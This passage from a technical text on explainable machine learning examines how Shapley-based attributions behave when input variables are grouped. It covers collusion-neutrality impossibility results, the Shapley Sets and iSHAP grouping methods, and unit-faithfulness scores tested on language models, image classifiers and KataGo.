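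A short proof uses models from the first table. Let a, b and c be the values that a rule gives to variables 1, 2 and 3 in x₁x₂x₃. Now take x₁x₃, where variable 2 does nothing and gets zero. If variables 1 and 2 collude, variable 1 counts only when variable 2 is present, so the model becomes x₁x₂x₃. By neutrality, variable 1 must have had a + b in x₁x₃. If variables 2 and 3 collude instead, the model again becomes x₁x₂x₃, so variable 3 must have had b + c. Efficiency requires these two values to add up to 1:

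a + 2b + c = 1

The same argument for x₂x₃ and x₁x₂ gives 2a + b + c = 1 and a + b + 2c = 1. The only solution is a = b = c = 1/4. These are the Banzhaf values, which add up to 3/4, but efficiency requires a sum of 1.

Harsanyi's paradox had already ruled out some combinations, but it depended on the assumption that symmetric players are treated equally. This proof doesn't need that assumption, so giving some variables more weight than others can't restore neutrality.

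Collusion can also be defined the opposite way, so that when either partner joins a coalition, the other joins too. Cho and Ju (2016), in *Inclusive Collusion Neutrality on Networks*, call this *inclusive* collusion and van den Brink's version *exclusive*. They prove the same impossibility for inclusive collusion, and for three players they also derive a total of 3/4 in their proof.

Starting from x₁x₃, exclusive collusion between variables 1 and 2 produces x₁x₂x₃, and inclusive collusion produces "(x₁ or x₂) and x₃". Three rows of the first table are thus one model before and after two kinds of collusion. Here is the combined value of variables 1 and 2 under three rules:

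| Rule | x₁x₃ | After exclusive collusion | After inclusive collusion | As one player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Equal division | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Equal division gives every player the same fraction of v(N). It is efficient and neutral to collusion as long as the number of players stays the same, but it gives 1/3 to a variable that the model ignores. According to van den Brink, it is the only rule that combines efficiency, collusion neutrality and symmetry. *Efficiency and Collusion Neutrality of Solutions for Cooperative TU-Games*, an earlier version of the 2012 paper, reports that replacing symmetry with linearity leaves only rules that divide the output in fixed proportions. Such a rule would give the fifth word of every sentence the same percentage of the output, whatever the word was. An explanation method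 should therefore give up other conditions before the null player property.

### Why the member sum is consistent with the theorem

The member sum satisfies the axioms of Lee and colleagues, including efficiency, the null-player axiom and partition invariance, so it seems to contradict the theorem.

There is no contradiction, because partition invariance compares two groupings of the variables under the same v, while collusion neutrality compares v with a different value function, v₁₂. However the variables are grouped, the member sum for {1,2} is computed from the original game, in which variables 1 and 2 are separate players. Replacing v with v₁₂ changes the member sum from 1/2 to 2/3 in the example.

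The credit given to {1,2} should often change when the model does. A model that needs variables 1 and 3 works differently from one that needs all three, and there is no reason for an explanation to give {1,2} the same credit in both. Two inputs can't agree to act as one for gain, as two people might.

Masking software can impose collusion on tokens, however. Suppose a model responds to "heavy" together with the token "thunder" and ignores the token "storms". The Shapley values of the two tokens of "thunderstorms" then add up to 1/2. Now suppose the software always shows or masks those two tokens together. If it masks both whenever it would have masked either, the collusion is exclusive and the sum rises to 2/3. If it shows both whenever it would have shown either, the collusion is inclusive and the sum falls to 1/3.

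The merged-player value of "thunderstorms" is 1/2 under all three masking rules, because it uses only inputs in which the word is completely present or completely absent, and the rules treat those inputs identically. The Owen values of the two tokens also add up to 1/2 under each rule. Neither result violates the theorem, because both methods require the partition in advance and guarantee neutrality only for whole groups in that partition. By contrast, the member sum is unaffected by regrouping but can change if the software masks the members of a group differently.

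### Permitting only some mergers

The theorem requires neutrality for every pair of players. Game theorists have tried to get around it by allowing only players connected in a network to collude. For text, an obvious network is a line in which each word connects to the next, so only neighbouring words can merge.

On a line, one rule that meets all three conditions is to unmask the words from right to left and credit each word with the change it causes. The total for a phrase is the output just after the phrase is complete minus the output just before it began, and collusion inside the phrase affects neither number. But the rule relies on a single ordering. In x₁x₂x₃, it gives all the credit to variable 1 because that variable is unmasked last. Averaging the two directions would give half the credit to each end variable and none to the middle one, although all three play identical roles.

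According to Cho and Ju, if the network restricts who may collude but leaves the game unchanged, a line is the only connected network on which exclusive collusion neutrality, efficiency and the null player property are compatible. Van den Brink restricts cooperation as well as collusion, so that a set of players achieves something together only if they are connected, and finds solutions on other networks without cycles. Park and Ju (2016) prove that, for these games, the three conditions are compatible exactly when the network is a tree.

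That restriction suits people who can work together only through an intermediary better than it suits words. On the line 1–2–3, variables 1 and 3 have no joint effect unless variable 2 is present, so x₁x₃ is treated as x₁x₂x₃. The *average tree solution*, one of the rules that satisfy the conditions in this setting, then gives each variable 1/3. Variable 2 gets a share only because it lies between the other two, even though the model doesn't use it.

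## What should decide the grouping

A rule that lets only neighbouring words merge fixes the possible groups in advance, but it can't group "not" with an adjective at the other end of a sentence without including every word between them. Analysts more often group variables because people think of them together, because they depend on each other in the data, or because the model combines them.

### Groups that mean something to people

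Grouping by meaning works best when someone has to act on the explanation. US law requires a lender that rejects an application to tell the applicant why. "Your late payments", which combines the three counts from the credit-scoring example, is a reason the applicant can check and act on. Chen, Chen and Ye suggest a similar group for car insurance, where a company might count past accidents separately by severity. Groups like these also stay the same when a firm retrains its model, so every customer sees the same headings.

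However, the model may combine variables that people would put under different headings. In *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024) trained a random forest on the records of 1,540 people in hospital with Covid-19. The model correctly predicted that a 55-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure would survive. Their method found that the model was combining the patient's age with the two conditions, and that the conditions counted for much less in someone younger than most of the other patients. A doctor would more naturally list age under personal details and diabetes under medical history. With those groups, the explanation would split the joint effect equally between the two headings, and it would not show that the patient's age had reduced the effect of the illnesses.

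### Inputs that vary together

The main argument for grouping dependent inputs is that their individual Shapley values can be unstable. Miroshnikov and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is the sum of three variables and the first two are nearly copies of each other. A model that adds all three fits the data, but so does one that doubles the first, ignores the second and adds the third. If each variable is 1 for some customer and 0 on average, the marginal Shapley values of the first two variables are 1 and 1 in the first model, and 2 and 0 in the second. When the two variables are grouped, their combined value is 2 in both models.

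Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that, on average over the data, the conditional Shapley values of two models can't differ by more than their predictions do. Marginal values may have no such limit when inputs are dependent, because two models that make the same predictions on real data can make different ones on the unrealistic inputs that the marginal calculation creates.

If the groups are independent of each other, their merged-player values are the same under marginal and conditional filling-in. Knowing the values in some groups then gives no information about the absent ones, so both methods draw the substitutes from the same distribution. Member sums can still differ because they also use inputs that contain only part of a group. In the earlier example where a model multiplies variable 2 by variable 3, the merged-player value of {1,2} is 6 under either method, but the member sum is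 6 with marginal filling-in and 5 with conditional.

To find such groups, Miroshnikov and colleagues use the *maximal information coefficient*, which measures dependence between two variables, including dependence that doesn't follow a straight line. It lays a grid over a scatter plot of the two variables and measures how much a point's column reveals about its row, a quantity known as mutual information. The coefficient is the highest score over all grids:

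maximum over grids of ( mutual information / log of the smaller of the number of rows and the number of columns )

The coefficient is at most 1, and it is 0 if the two variables are independent. The software uses 1 minus the coefficient as the distance between two variables, and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members. The analyst chooses the distance at which merging stops.

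In a test with seven simulated variables, three were noisy versions of the square, the sine and half the value of a fourth. Two others traced a noisy circle, and the last was independent. With a cut-off of 0.7, the method recovered exactly these groups. Clustering by ordinary correlation with the same cut-off grouped only the fourth variable and the noisy version of half its value, and left the other five ungrouped.

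The coefficient compares only two variables at a time, so it can miss a group. Suppose two variables record coin tosses and a third records whether they match. Each pair is independent, but any two of the variables determine the third. The method would leave all three separate, and the guarantee for independent groups would not apply.

Miroshnikov and colleagues also tested the instability on trained models. They simulated 25,000 records in which the outcome was three times variable 2 times variable 3, plus a little noise. Variable 1 had no role in the outcome but closely tracked variable 2. They then trained two models, XGBoost and a gradient boosting machine, both of which build many decision trees one after another. XGBoost ignored variable 1, while the other model relied on it heavily. These are the typical (root-mean-square) differences between the two models over 1,000 records, for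 predictions with a typical size of 1.37:

| Quantity | Difference between the models |
|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.09 |
| Marginal value of variable 1 | 0.181 |
| Marginal value of variable 2 | 0.186 |
| Marginal value of variable 3 | 0.051 |
| Merged-player value of {1,2} | 0.052 |

Merging the dependent pair made its value much more stable. The paper reports a difference of 0.49 for variable 3 after the merger, which must be a misprint. The differences in the two groups' values have to add up to the difference in predictions, so the difference for variable 3 can't be much above 0.14. For the same reason, the sum of the separate values of variables 1 and 2 can't differ by much more than 0.14, so adding those values without merging the variables would also have helped.

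Grouping variables by dependence can hide what an auditor wants to know. If race and postcode closely track each other, one number for both will be stable, but it won't show whether a lender's model uses race directly. Separate marginal values would help show that, though they might change when the lender retrains the model.

### When no interaction crosses a boundary

Grouping by what the model combines has a clear ideal case, in which every non-zero interaction effect lies inside a single group. By the gap formula, each group's member sum then equals its merged-player value:

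member sum of S = merged-player value of S = Σ over all non-empty T ⊆ S of I(T) = v(S) − v(∅)

The Owen values of the members add up to the same number. Merging two whole groups adds their values and doesn't change the other groups' values, so the dispute over partition invariance doesn't matter for such mergers. Only the whole-group share can differ, because it leaves out partial interactions.

This *no-crossing condition* is sufficient but not necessary for agreement. In the model x₁x₃, the only effect crosses the boundary of {1,2}, yet the members' Shapley values sum to 1/2, which is also the merged player's value.

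The smallest groups that satisfy the condition can be found by linking any two variables that share an effect, then putting all variables connected by a chain of links into one group. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) uses this procedure for neural additive models. These models add up the outputs of small networks that each take only a few variables, so their design shows which variables can interact. If one network takes variables 1 and 2 and another takes 2 and 3, all three belong to one group, although variables 1 and 3 never interact directly.

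Long chains of interactions can make the result useless. In the four-variable game, the effect of 12 connects all four variables, so the only partition without a crossing is a single group worth 21. For models like this, a useful partition has to split some interactions between groups.

### Shapley Sets

Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, search for groups without crossing interactions by comparing sets of variables. With v(∅) set to 0, two sets A and B interact if

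|v(A ∪ B) − v(A) − v(B)| > ε

where ε is a threshold. The search starts with one variable as A and all the others as B. If they interact, it splits B in half and tests each half against A, continuing down to single variables, which join A if they interact with it. It then tests the enlarged A against the remaining variables. When A stops growing, it becomes a finished group and the search starts again with the next variable. The number of tests grows roughly as n log n, far more slowly than the number of subsets.

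Shapley Sets attributes v(S), the value of the group on its own, to each group S. Sivill and Flach prove that, if no variables in different groups interact, this equals the Shapley value the group would get as a single merged player. Take the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃ with independent inputs that average 0. At the input (1, 1, 1), all three variables have a Shapley value of 1. Shapley Sets gives 1 to variable 1 and 2 to the pair of variables 2 and 3. These attributions match the effect of setting a variable to 0, which lowers the output by 1 for variable 1 and by 2 for either variable in the pair.

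On three invented formulas with seven variables each, Shapley Sets correctly found every group and had an average error of 0, compared with 0.335, 1.143 and 0.540 for Shapley values. The error comparison is unfair because the "true" answer assigns the group's whole value to each of its members. Shapley values divide that amount among the members, so they could not match it.

A test with a redundant input is more informative. Sivill and Flach added a copy of one variable to simulated data and trained a new model. The error of conditional Shapley values rose from 0.073 to 0.150, while the error of Shapley Sets rose only from 0.071 to 0.074 because the method grouped the copy with the original variable.

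Sivill and Flach also removed the top-ranked item from real inputs and measured how far the prediction remained from the baseline. On Boston housing data, the distance was 0.007 for Shapley Sets with conditional filling-in and 0.046 for Kernel SHAP, a standard approximation. But the top-ranked item can be a whole group in Shapley Sets, while it is always a single variable in Kernel SHAP. They acknowledge that this difference may make the measure less reliable.

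The search can fail when an effect disappears if any one of three or more variables is masked. In the four-variable game, it starts with variable 1 and adds variable 2. It then tests {1,2} against {3,4} and finds an interaction of 21 − 6 − 0 = 15. But when it tests variables 3 and 4 one at a time, it finds no interaction, so it leaves both out of the group. The final groups {1,2}, {3} and {4} get 6, 0 and 0, which leaves 15 of the 21 points unexplained. The same problem arises in text when a phrase works only as a whole. It mostly doesn't arise with numerical data, because a product of three numbers still changes when two of them vary and the third keeps an ordinary non-zero value.

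Under conditional filling-in, it is also hard to set the threshold for how much correlation should count as an interaction, and Sivill and Flach found that the groups varied widely.

### A partition for each prediction

Xu and colleagues accept some crossing interactions in return for smaller groups. Their method, iSHAP, looks for the partition that minimises

( v(N) − Σ over all groups S of v(S) )² + λ × Σ over all groups S of |S|(|S| − 1)/2

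again with v(∅) set to 0. The first bracket is the sum of all interaction effects that cross a boundary. The second sum counts the pairs of variables that share a group, and the analyst chooses λ, the penalty for each pair. In the four-variable game, three partitions can win:

| Partition | Squared error | Pairs within groups | Best when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4} | 0 | 6 | below 45 |
| {1,2}, {3}, {4} | 225 | 1 | between 45 and 216 |
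| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 441 | 0 | above 216 |

The grouping therefore depends on both the model's interactions and the choice of λ, which sets how much of the output an explanation may misstate to keep its groups small.

Checking every partition would take too long, so iSHAP first measures how each pair of variables interacts in randomly chosen contexts. It uses a t-test to check whether the average interaction differs from zero, and links the pairs for which it does. It then considers only groups whose members are connected by these links. An exact version checks all the remaining partitions, while a faster one starts with single variables and repeatedly makes the merger that most improves the objective. Finally, iSHAP gives each group its merged-player value.

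Because the test uses averages, it can miss interactions that change sign. Suppose a model outputs 1 when an odd number of three variables is present. Any two of them interact by −2 when the third is absent and by +2 when it is present. If both contexts are equally likely, the average is zero for every pair, and iSHAP leaves all three variables separate. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the risk of missing such pairs, but find that the test helps overall by screening out spurious interactions. The objective has a similar weakness, since crossing effects of +5 and −5 add up to zero error.

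On simulated models with known groups, iSHAP recovered the groups more accurately than n-Shapley values, and the fast version did almost as well as the exact one. Xu and colleagues also built new records by taking each variable at random from one of two real records, then predicted the model's output for each new record by adding up the contributions from the two real records' explanations. On a credit dataset, these predictions had an R² of 0.9 with iSHAP, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 with SHAP, LIME and n-Shapley values. This is some evidence that the contributions carry over from one record to another. The exact version could handle 32 variables in an hour, and the fast version could handle hundreds.

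For the Covid patient, iSHAP assigns 28.8 percentage points to the group of age, diabetes and high blood pressure, with 10.2 from their separate effects and 18.6 from their interaction. The SHAP values of the three add up to 31.6. The difference of 2.8 could come entirely from estimation error or a difference in v, rather than from treating the three variables as one player. Over all the variables, the SHAP values add up to 39.5 and the iSHAP values to 35.9, although both explain the same prediction.

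### When the grounds disagree

Dependence in the data and interaction in the model can point to opposite groupings. Take one model that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always equal to each other. Take another that multiplies two independent inputs, each 1 or −1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the interaction effects are:

| Model | Dependence between inputs | I({1,2}), marginal | I({1,2}), conditional |
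|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | complete | 0 | −1 |
| x₁ × x₂ | none | 1 | 1 |

Clustering by dependence would group the inputs of the first model but not those of the second. With marginal filling-in, a method based on interactions would group only the second model's inputs. With conditional filling-in, that method would also group the first model's inputs, because they carry the same information.

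Sivill and Flach suggest running their search with both marginal and conditional filling-in to find out where an interaction comes from. Suppose the model is x₁ + 2x₂x₃, and x₁ depends on x₂ in the data. The marginal search keeps x₁ separate, while the conditional search groups all three variables. x₁ must then be in the larger group because of the data, not the model's formula.

The right basis for grouping depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer tracing an error needs groups based on which inputs the model combines, while a firm that retrains its model every month has good reason to group inputs that carry the same information. For a rejected applicant, familiar headings matter more, but the lender should check that inputs under different headings don't interact strongly before presenting each heading as a separate reason.

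### Comparing explanations with different groups

Groups based on meaning or dependence can stay the same for every input. Shapley Sets is also meant to produce one partition for the whole model, since it tests for interactions on randomly drawn records rather than the input being explained. But iSHAP creates a new partition for each prediction. For an 80-year-old with the same illnesses as the Covid patient, it might put age in its own group. A doctor comparing how much age mattered for the two patients would then find a separate number for age in only one of the explanations.

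Even when a group appears in both explanations, its two values may not be comparable, because the value it gets as a merged player depends on how the other variables are grouped. For two inputs with identical interaction effects, {1,2} could get different values if sampling error led the search to merge variables 3 and 4 for only one of the inputs.

One solution is to recalculate both explanations with a shared partition, formed by merging any groups that overlap. If one input has the groups {1,2}, {3} and {4}, and another has {1}, {2,3} and {4}, the shared partition is {1,2,3} and {4}. When no interaction crosses a group boundary in either original partition, this takes no further model runs, because the value of {1,2,3} is the sum of values already in each explanation. With iSHAP, some interactions usually cross these boundaries, so the values have to be recalculated. The shared groups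 also grow as more inputs are compared, and comparing a few hundred customers could easily produce one group that contains every variable.

Adding up the members' separate values avoids the recalculation, but it brings back the problems of masking half a word or one column of a category. For routine comparisons between people, it is usually better to fix one partition before looking at any predictions and use it for everyone. Searching for the best grouping of a single input can then supplement those values by showing, for example, that a patient's age changed the effect of an illness in another group.

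## Tests of whether a model uses a group as a unit

An engineer who groups variables because the model combines them needs a way to check that it does. *Unit faithfulness* is the degree to which a model uses a group's members together rather than separately. Zheng and colleagues propose three scores for it and test them on synthetic functions, film reviews and images. They also apply their group attribution method to the game of Go.

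### Three scores

All three scores come from interaction effects. Take one member i of a group S. Its Shapley value has two parts: U, an equal share of the interactions that include the whole group, and P, its share of the partial interactions. The score R compares their sizes:

R(i) = |U| / ( |U| + |P| )

The other two scores ignore the signs of the effects from the start. Write |I(T)| for the size of the AND effect of T plus the size of its OR effect. Then

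R'(i) = ( Σ over all T ⊇ S of |I(T)| / |T| ) ÷ ( Σ over all T that contain i of |I(T)| / |T| )

Q(S) = ( Σ over all T ⊇ S of |S| × |I(T)| / |T| ) ÷ ( Σ over all T that touch S of |T∩S| × |I(T)| / |T| )

R and R' describe one member, and Q describes the group. Each score is 0 when no interaction includes the whole group, and 1 when the group has no partial interactions.

For {1,2} in the four-variable game, the whole-group share is 12, so U is 6 for each member. Variable 1 has no partial interactions, which gives R(1) = 1. Variable 2 gets 1 point from the effect of {2,3,4}, which gives R(2) = 6/7. Every effect in this game is positive, so R' has the same values as R. Q is 12/13, or 0.92, because 12 of the pair's 13 points come from interactions that include both variables.

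| Group | Effects that include the whole group | All effects that touch it | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| {3,4} | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| {1,2} | 12 | 13 | 0.92 |
| {1,3} | 6 | 10 | 0.60 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 12 | 21 | 0.57 |
| {1,2,3} | 9 | 17 | 0.53 |

The smaller effects inside the complete input lower its score to only 0.57. Merging can be harmful even for a group that scores 1, such as {3,4}, where it lowers the two variables' combined credit from 8 to 5.5.

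R adds the effects before taking absolute values, so effects with opposite signs can cancel. Suppose the pair {1,2} has an effect of 6, {1,3} has an effect of 6 and {1,4} has an effect of −6. Variable 1 gets 3 points from its own pair, {1,2}, and 3 and −3 from the partial interactions, {1,3} and {1,4}. The 3 and −3 cancel, so R(1) is 1, as if variable 1 worked only with variable 2. R'(1) is 1/3 and Q is 1/2, which better describe a variable with three partners. Effects that include the whole group can also cancel, and R is then close to 0 even if those effects are large.

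Such cancellation seems to be common in trained networks. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) measures it with a coefficient between 0 and 1 and reports averages of 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks. Neither average is close to 0 or 1, so positive and negative effects partly offset each other in a typical input.

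R' and Q carry nearly the same information. From the formulas, Q is the harmonic mean of the members' R' values, which is the number of members divided by the sum of 1/R'. For {1,2}, Q is 2 / (1 + 7/6) = 12/13. Because Q is a harmonic mean, it must lie between the lowest and highest R' in the group, which makes published figures easy to check.

### Networks trained on known functions

Nobody knows in advance which interactions a network has learned from real data. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained multilayer perceptrons to reproduce 20 functions whose interactions they had chosen. Each function is a weighted sum of products of variables that are 0 or 1. The four-variable game has this form:

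f(x) = 12x₁x₂x₃x₄ + 6x₁x₂ + 3x₂x₃x₄

They sorted groups into three types. A group is *purely faithful* if at least one product contains all its members and no product contains only some of them. It is *purely unfaithful* if at least one product contains only some of its members and none contains them all. It is *partially faithful* if at least one product contains all its members and at least one other contains only some. In the game, {3,4} is purely faithful and {1,2} is partially faithful. If the product of all four variables were missing, {1,3} would be purely unfaithful.

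| Type of group | Average R | Average R' | Average Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely faithful | 0.944 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Partially faithful | 0.471 | 0.608 | 0.590 |
| Purely unfaithful | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

The scores separate the types clearly, mostly because of how the types are defined. If a network reproduced its function exactly and the software extracted the effects exactly, every purely faithful group would score 1 and every purely unfaithful group would score 0. The actual averages were 0.948 and 0.013, so training and extraction introduced little error. The figure of 0.590 for partially faithful groups depends on which functions the researchers picked, because scores vary within this type. For example, {1,2} scores 0.92 and {1,3} scores 0.60.

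The conference slides by Zheng and colleagues define a purely faithful group more strictly, as one that lies inside one product and shares no variable with any other product. A group that fits neither of the other definitions counts as purely unfaithful. {3,4} lies inside two products, so it would be purely unfaithful under the slides' definitions. Its Q is 1, however, so only the paper's definition fits the scores.

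This is still the most informative of their experiments, because the right answer is known and the network could have failed to learn it. But the setting is easy, because 0 is an ordinary value for every variable. Setting a variable to 0 therefore doesn't give the network an unfamiliar input, whereas removing half the words from a sentence usually does. The functions are also sums of products, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether the software can detect an OR interaction.

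Zheng and colleagues also rebuilt each network's output from a group's share, the Shapley values of the variables outside the group, and the partial interactions. The errors were close to zero whichever group they chose. Like their check of Theorem 3.6, this test only confirms an identity, so even an untrained network would pass it.

A version of the check that could fail would keep only the strongest effects and measure the error, which would test whether a short list of effects describes the model well. But a short list can also describe a model that treats every variable separately, so a low error wouldn't show that the model uses any particular group as a unit.

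### Phrases in film reviews

For text, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, BERT-large and LLaMA, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They chose ten words in each sentence as the variables. They marked phrases that people would read as units and picked other groups at random for comparison.

One sentence praises "the mesmerizing performances of the leads", and the group is "mesmerizing performances". The other describes a film as one of the scariest in a long time, "easily rivaling blair witch or the others", and the group is "rivaling blair", which splits the film title "blair witch".

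| Group | Model | Q | R for each word | R' for each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mesmerizing performances | BERT-large | 0.743 | 0.690, 0.677 | 0.682, 0.685 |
| mesmerizing performances | LLaMA | 0.746 | 0.611, 0.726 | 0.652, 0.739 |
| rivaling blair | BERT-large | 0.425 | 0.145, 0.250 | 0.391, 0.466 |

The natural phrase scores higher than the broken one on every measure. For "rivaling blair", R is much lower than R', which means the effects involving both words cancel more than the partial effects do.

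Q is the harmonic mean of the two R' values, so it must lie between them, but the published Q for "mesmerizing performances" is above both of them in both models. Recalculating Q from the published R' values gives 0.68 for BERT-large and 0.69 for LLaMA. For "rivaling blair" it gives 0.425, as published. Either some of the published numbers are wrong or the software used a slightly different formula. The natural phrase, "mesmerizing performances", would still score higher with the recalculated values, but by less.

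Zheng and colleagues set no threshold for judging whether 0.68 is high. The zero they found for purely unfaithful groups isn't the right comparison for a real sentence, because an effect that involves eight of ten words includes most pairs of words, whether or not the pair means anything. The following calculation, which isn't in the paper, gives the Q that a group would get among ten variables if its members had nothing special in common. The middle column assumes that every possible set has an effect of the same size. The right-hand column gives the approximate score if the model's outputs were random noise.

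| Variables in the group | Q with equal effects | Q with random outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Noise gives higher scores because it builds up in the large sets. The effect of a pair is calculated by adding and subtracting four model outputs, and the effect of all ten variables by adding and subtracting 1,024. Zhou and colleagues prove that the variances add if the errors in the outputs are independent, so the typical error for a pair is twice that of a single output, and for all ten variables it is 32 times as large. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) also warns that a little noise in the output can change the extracted effects considerably, especially those of large sets. Li and Zhang's search can remove some of this noise, so the chance level may be lower than 0.54 in practice.

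By this standard, the score of 0.425 for "rivaling blair" is about what any two words would get, so it doesn't show that the model keeps these two words apart. The score of 0.68 for "mesmerizing performances" is above the chance level, but by much less than 0.68. The table also shows that a score of 0.3 would be ordinary for two words but rather high for four, so it is a mistake to compare the raw scores of groups of different sizes.

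Another reason to doubt that 0.68 reflects a phrase is that "mesmerizing" is praise whatever noun follows it, so one would expect a sentiment model to give the word a sizeable effect by itself. Any such effect counts as a partial interaction and lowers Q. A high Q could mean that the model needs both words, or that much of the effect strength belongs to large sets that happen to include them.

The existing data could settle this. Ten words form 45 pairs, and once the software has the effects for a sentence, it can score every pair without running the language model again. If "mesmerizing performances" ranked near the top of the 45, and "blair witch" ranked well above "rivaling blair", that would be fair evidence that the score identifies phrases. Two chosen examples from separate sentences are weak evidence, because the sentences differ in length, in vocabulary and in how much the highlighted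 words affect the prediction.

The choice of ten words can also affect the result. The first sentence has 15 words and the second has 20, so some words are not variables. If those words stay visible, any interaction with them becomes part of the effects of the words that can be masked. For example, if "witch" were always visible, the film title would appear as an effect of "blair" alone. The same thing happens in the four-variable game if variables 3 and 4 are always present. Variables 1 and 2 then have a joint effect of 18 and variable 2 has an effect of 3 by itself, so Q falls from 12/13 to 6/7.

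A model that had learned the title correctly would also give "rivaling blair" a low score, because the researchers drew the group's boundary through the title. The second sentence therefore doesn't support Zheng and colleagues' broader claim that a group mixing relevant and irrelevant tokens usually reveals a flaw in what the model has learned.

### Regions of a picture

The picture experiments use the image classifiers VGG-11 and ResNet-20 and the standard datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). Zheng and colleagues divided each picture into an 8 × 8 grid and chose ten regions by hand as the variables. Some were neighbours that together showed something recognisable, and these formed the true group. The others were random, and a random set formed the false group. In one photograph, three regions covering a horse's head scored high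 on all three measures, while randomly selected regions scored low.

This comparison is flawed because the true groups differ from the false ones in two ways. They show a recognisable part of an object, and their regions are next to each other. Both classifiers are convolutional networks, which process a picture through small filters that each cover a few neighbouring pixels. Such a network would tend to combine adjacent regions even if they showed half a horse's ear and some grass.

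A fairer control would be a compact group of the same size that straddles the outline of the head. If the head still scored higher, the result would be evidence about the concept and not just about distance. Averages over many pictures would also help, since readers can't judge from a few photographs how often the scores fail.

In their summary for general readers, Zheng and colleagues write that their results "aligned better with human intuition". The experiments include no other method for comparison, so it isn't clear what the results were better than. As in the tests of ShapBPT, agreement with intuition also has limited value, because a network may well combine a horse's head with the fence behind it.

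### Shapes on a Go board

Go is a harder case because nobody can say in advance which shapes a strong program should use. KataGo plays better than any human. It combines a search through possible moves with a *value network*, which estimates the probability that White will win from a given position. Zheng and colleagues explain only the value network. They had KataGo play 40 moves against itself, and professional players chose five white and five black stones as the variables. The other stones stayed fixed on the board.

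The score to be explained is the log-odds of a white win, corrected for the number of stones. Zhou and colleagues introduced this correction in the earlier Go study. In real games the two sides have about the same number of stones, so few training positions have, say, five more white stones than black. When masking creates such positions, the average score levels off instead of rising steadily with White's surplus. This flattening produces interaction effects among large sets of stones that are unrelated to the shapes the stones form.

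To remove it, Zhou and colleagues subtract a number a_k from the score of each masked position, where k is the number of white stones minus the number of black ones:

u(T) = v(T) − a_k

Each a_k starts as the average score of all masked positions with that surplus. The software then adjusts a_k and the split into AND and OR effects together to minimize the total effect size. The plus sign in Zheng and colleagues' printed formula is probably a misprint, because it would double the shift instead of removing it.

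The correction changes how the total is divided among the stones, but not the total itself. The surplus is zero both when all ten stones are present and when none are, so a₀ cancels in the difference. By symmetry, the correction shifts the Shapley value of every white stone by one amount and that of every black stone by the same amount in the opposite direction. Each stone is left with roughly its value beyond that of an average stone of its colour, so a small number doesn't mean that the stone does nothing.

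Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 50 positions. After the correction, more than 90% of the effects were small, but a single position still needed about 100 to 250 effects, which is too many to teach. So they looked for combinations of stones that recur in several interactions, marked 50 such groups with the help of professional players, and calculated the whole-group share of each.

Some results made sense to the players. In one position, white stones 1 and 5 with black stone 8 had a higher share than stones 1 and 2 with stone 8. The players agreed that stone 5 was worth more than stone 2 because it protected the white stones around it. Other results baffled them. In another position, stones 1, 2, 3 and 4 had a share of 1.34, in White's favour, but replacing stone 4 with stone 9 changed the share to −1.71.

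Several of the cases that seemed to fit rest on a faulty comparison. A larger group can have a lower share because fewer interactions include all of its members, as in the four-variable game. The researchers nevertheless concluded that white stone 1 was a low-value move because adding it to the group {2,3,8} lowered the group's share. Removing stone 1 from the full position and measuring the change in White's score would test the move's value directly, and takes one run of the network.

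The size of the raw effects is another warning. Zhou and colleagues let the search alter the score of each masked position by up to 0.38, to absorb noise. They set this limit at 1% of the average strength of the strongest effects, measured before the AND and OR parts were separated, so those effects must have averaged about 38 on the log-odds scale. A log-odds score of 38 would mean a chance of winning practically indistinguishable from 100%. Effects of that size almost certainly come from adding and subtracting hundreds of outputs, not from shapes worth that much to White. An adjustment of 0.38 isn't negligible either, since it is enough to turn an even position into a 59% chance of winning.

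In the later study, Zheng and colleagues hired five expert players and looked at more positions. Their candidate groups were classical shapes that the players marked and the sets with the strongest interaction effects. On the players' advice, they left out groups of more than six stones, whose influence was often negligible and probably noise. Some of the network's groups didn't match the players' intuition, and the players said they had learned something new. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people judge a shape by reading a few moves ahead, while the network has learned statistical patterns from a huge number of games.

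That may be true, but the study cannot test it. It counts a shape as agreement if the players recognise it and as new knowledge if it puzzles them, so no result could count against the method. In the earlier study, the players were also co-authors. A puzzling shape might equally be a mistake by the value network that KataGo's search would normally correct. Running the search from positions with and without the shape would help to tell a discovery from an error.

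The Go studies also don't test unit faithfulness in the strict sense. They don't report R, R' or Q. They report the whole-group share, which measures how much the interactions involving the whole group favour White. Zhou and colleagues note that a share near zero can hide strong effects of opposite sign.

### One model, several scores

Like the whole-group share, Q depends on how the software splits the output into AND and OR effects, and the sparsest split isn't always unique. For the model that counts how many of two words are present, the pair's Q is 0 with the separate effects and 1 with the joint ones. A search that starts from an even split would stay with the separate effects here, but such a search doesn't always avoid the ambiguity. For the model "(x₁ or x₂) and x₃", Q for the pair {1,2} is 0.4 with AND effects, 1 with OR effects and 0.7 with an even mixture, and all three descriptions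 are equally sparse.

How masked variables are filled in can change the score just as much. In the toy case where a model ignores an exact copy of its only useful variable, the pair scores 0 with marginal filling-in. With conditional filling-in, the sparsest description is a single OR effect of 5. The pair then scores 1, even though the model doesn't use the copy.

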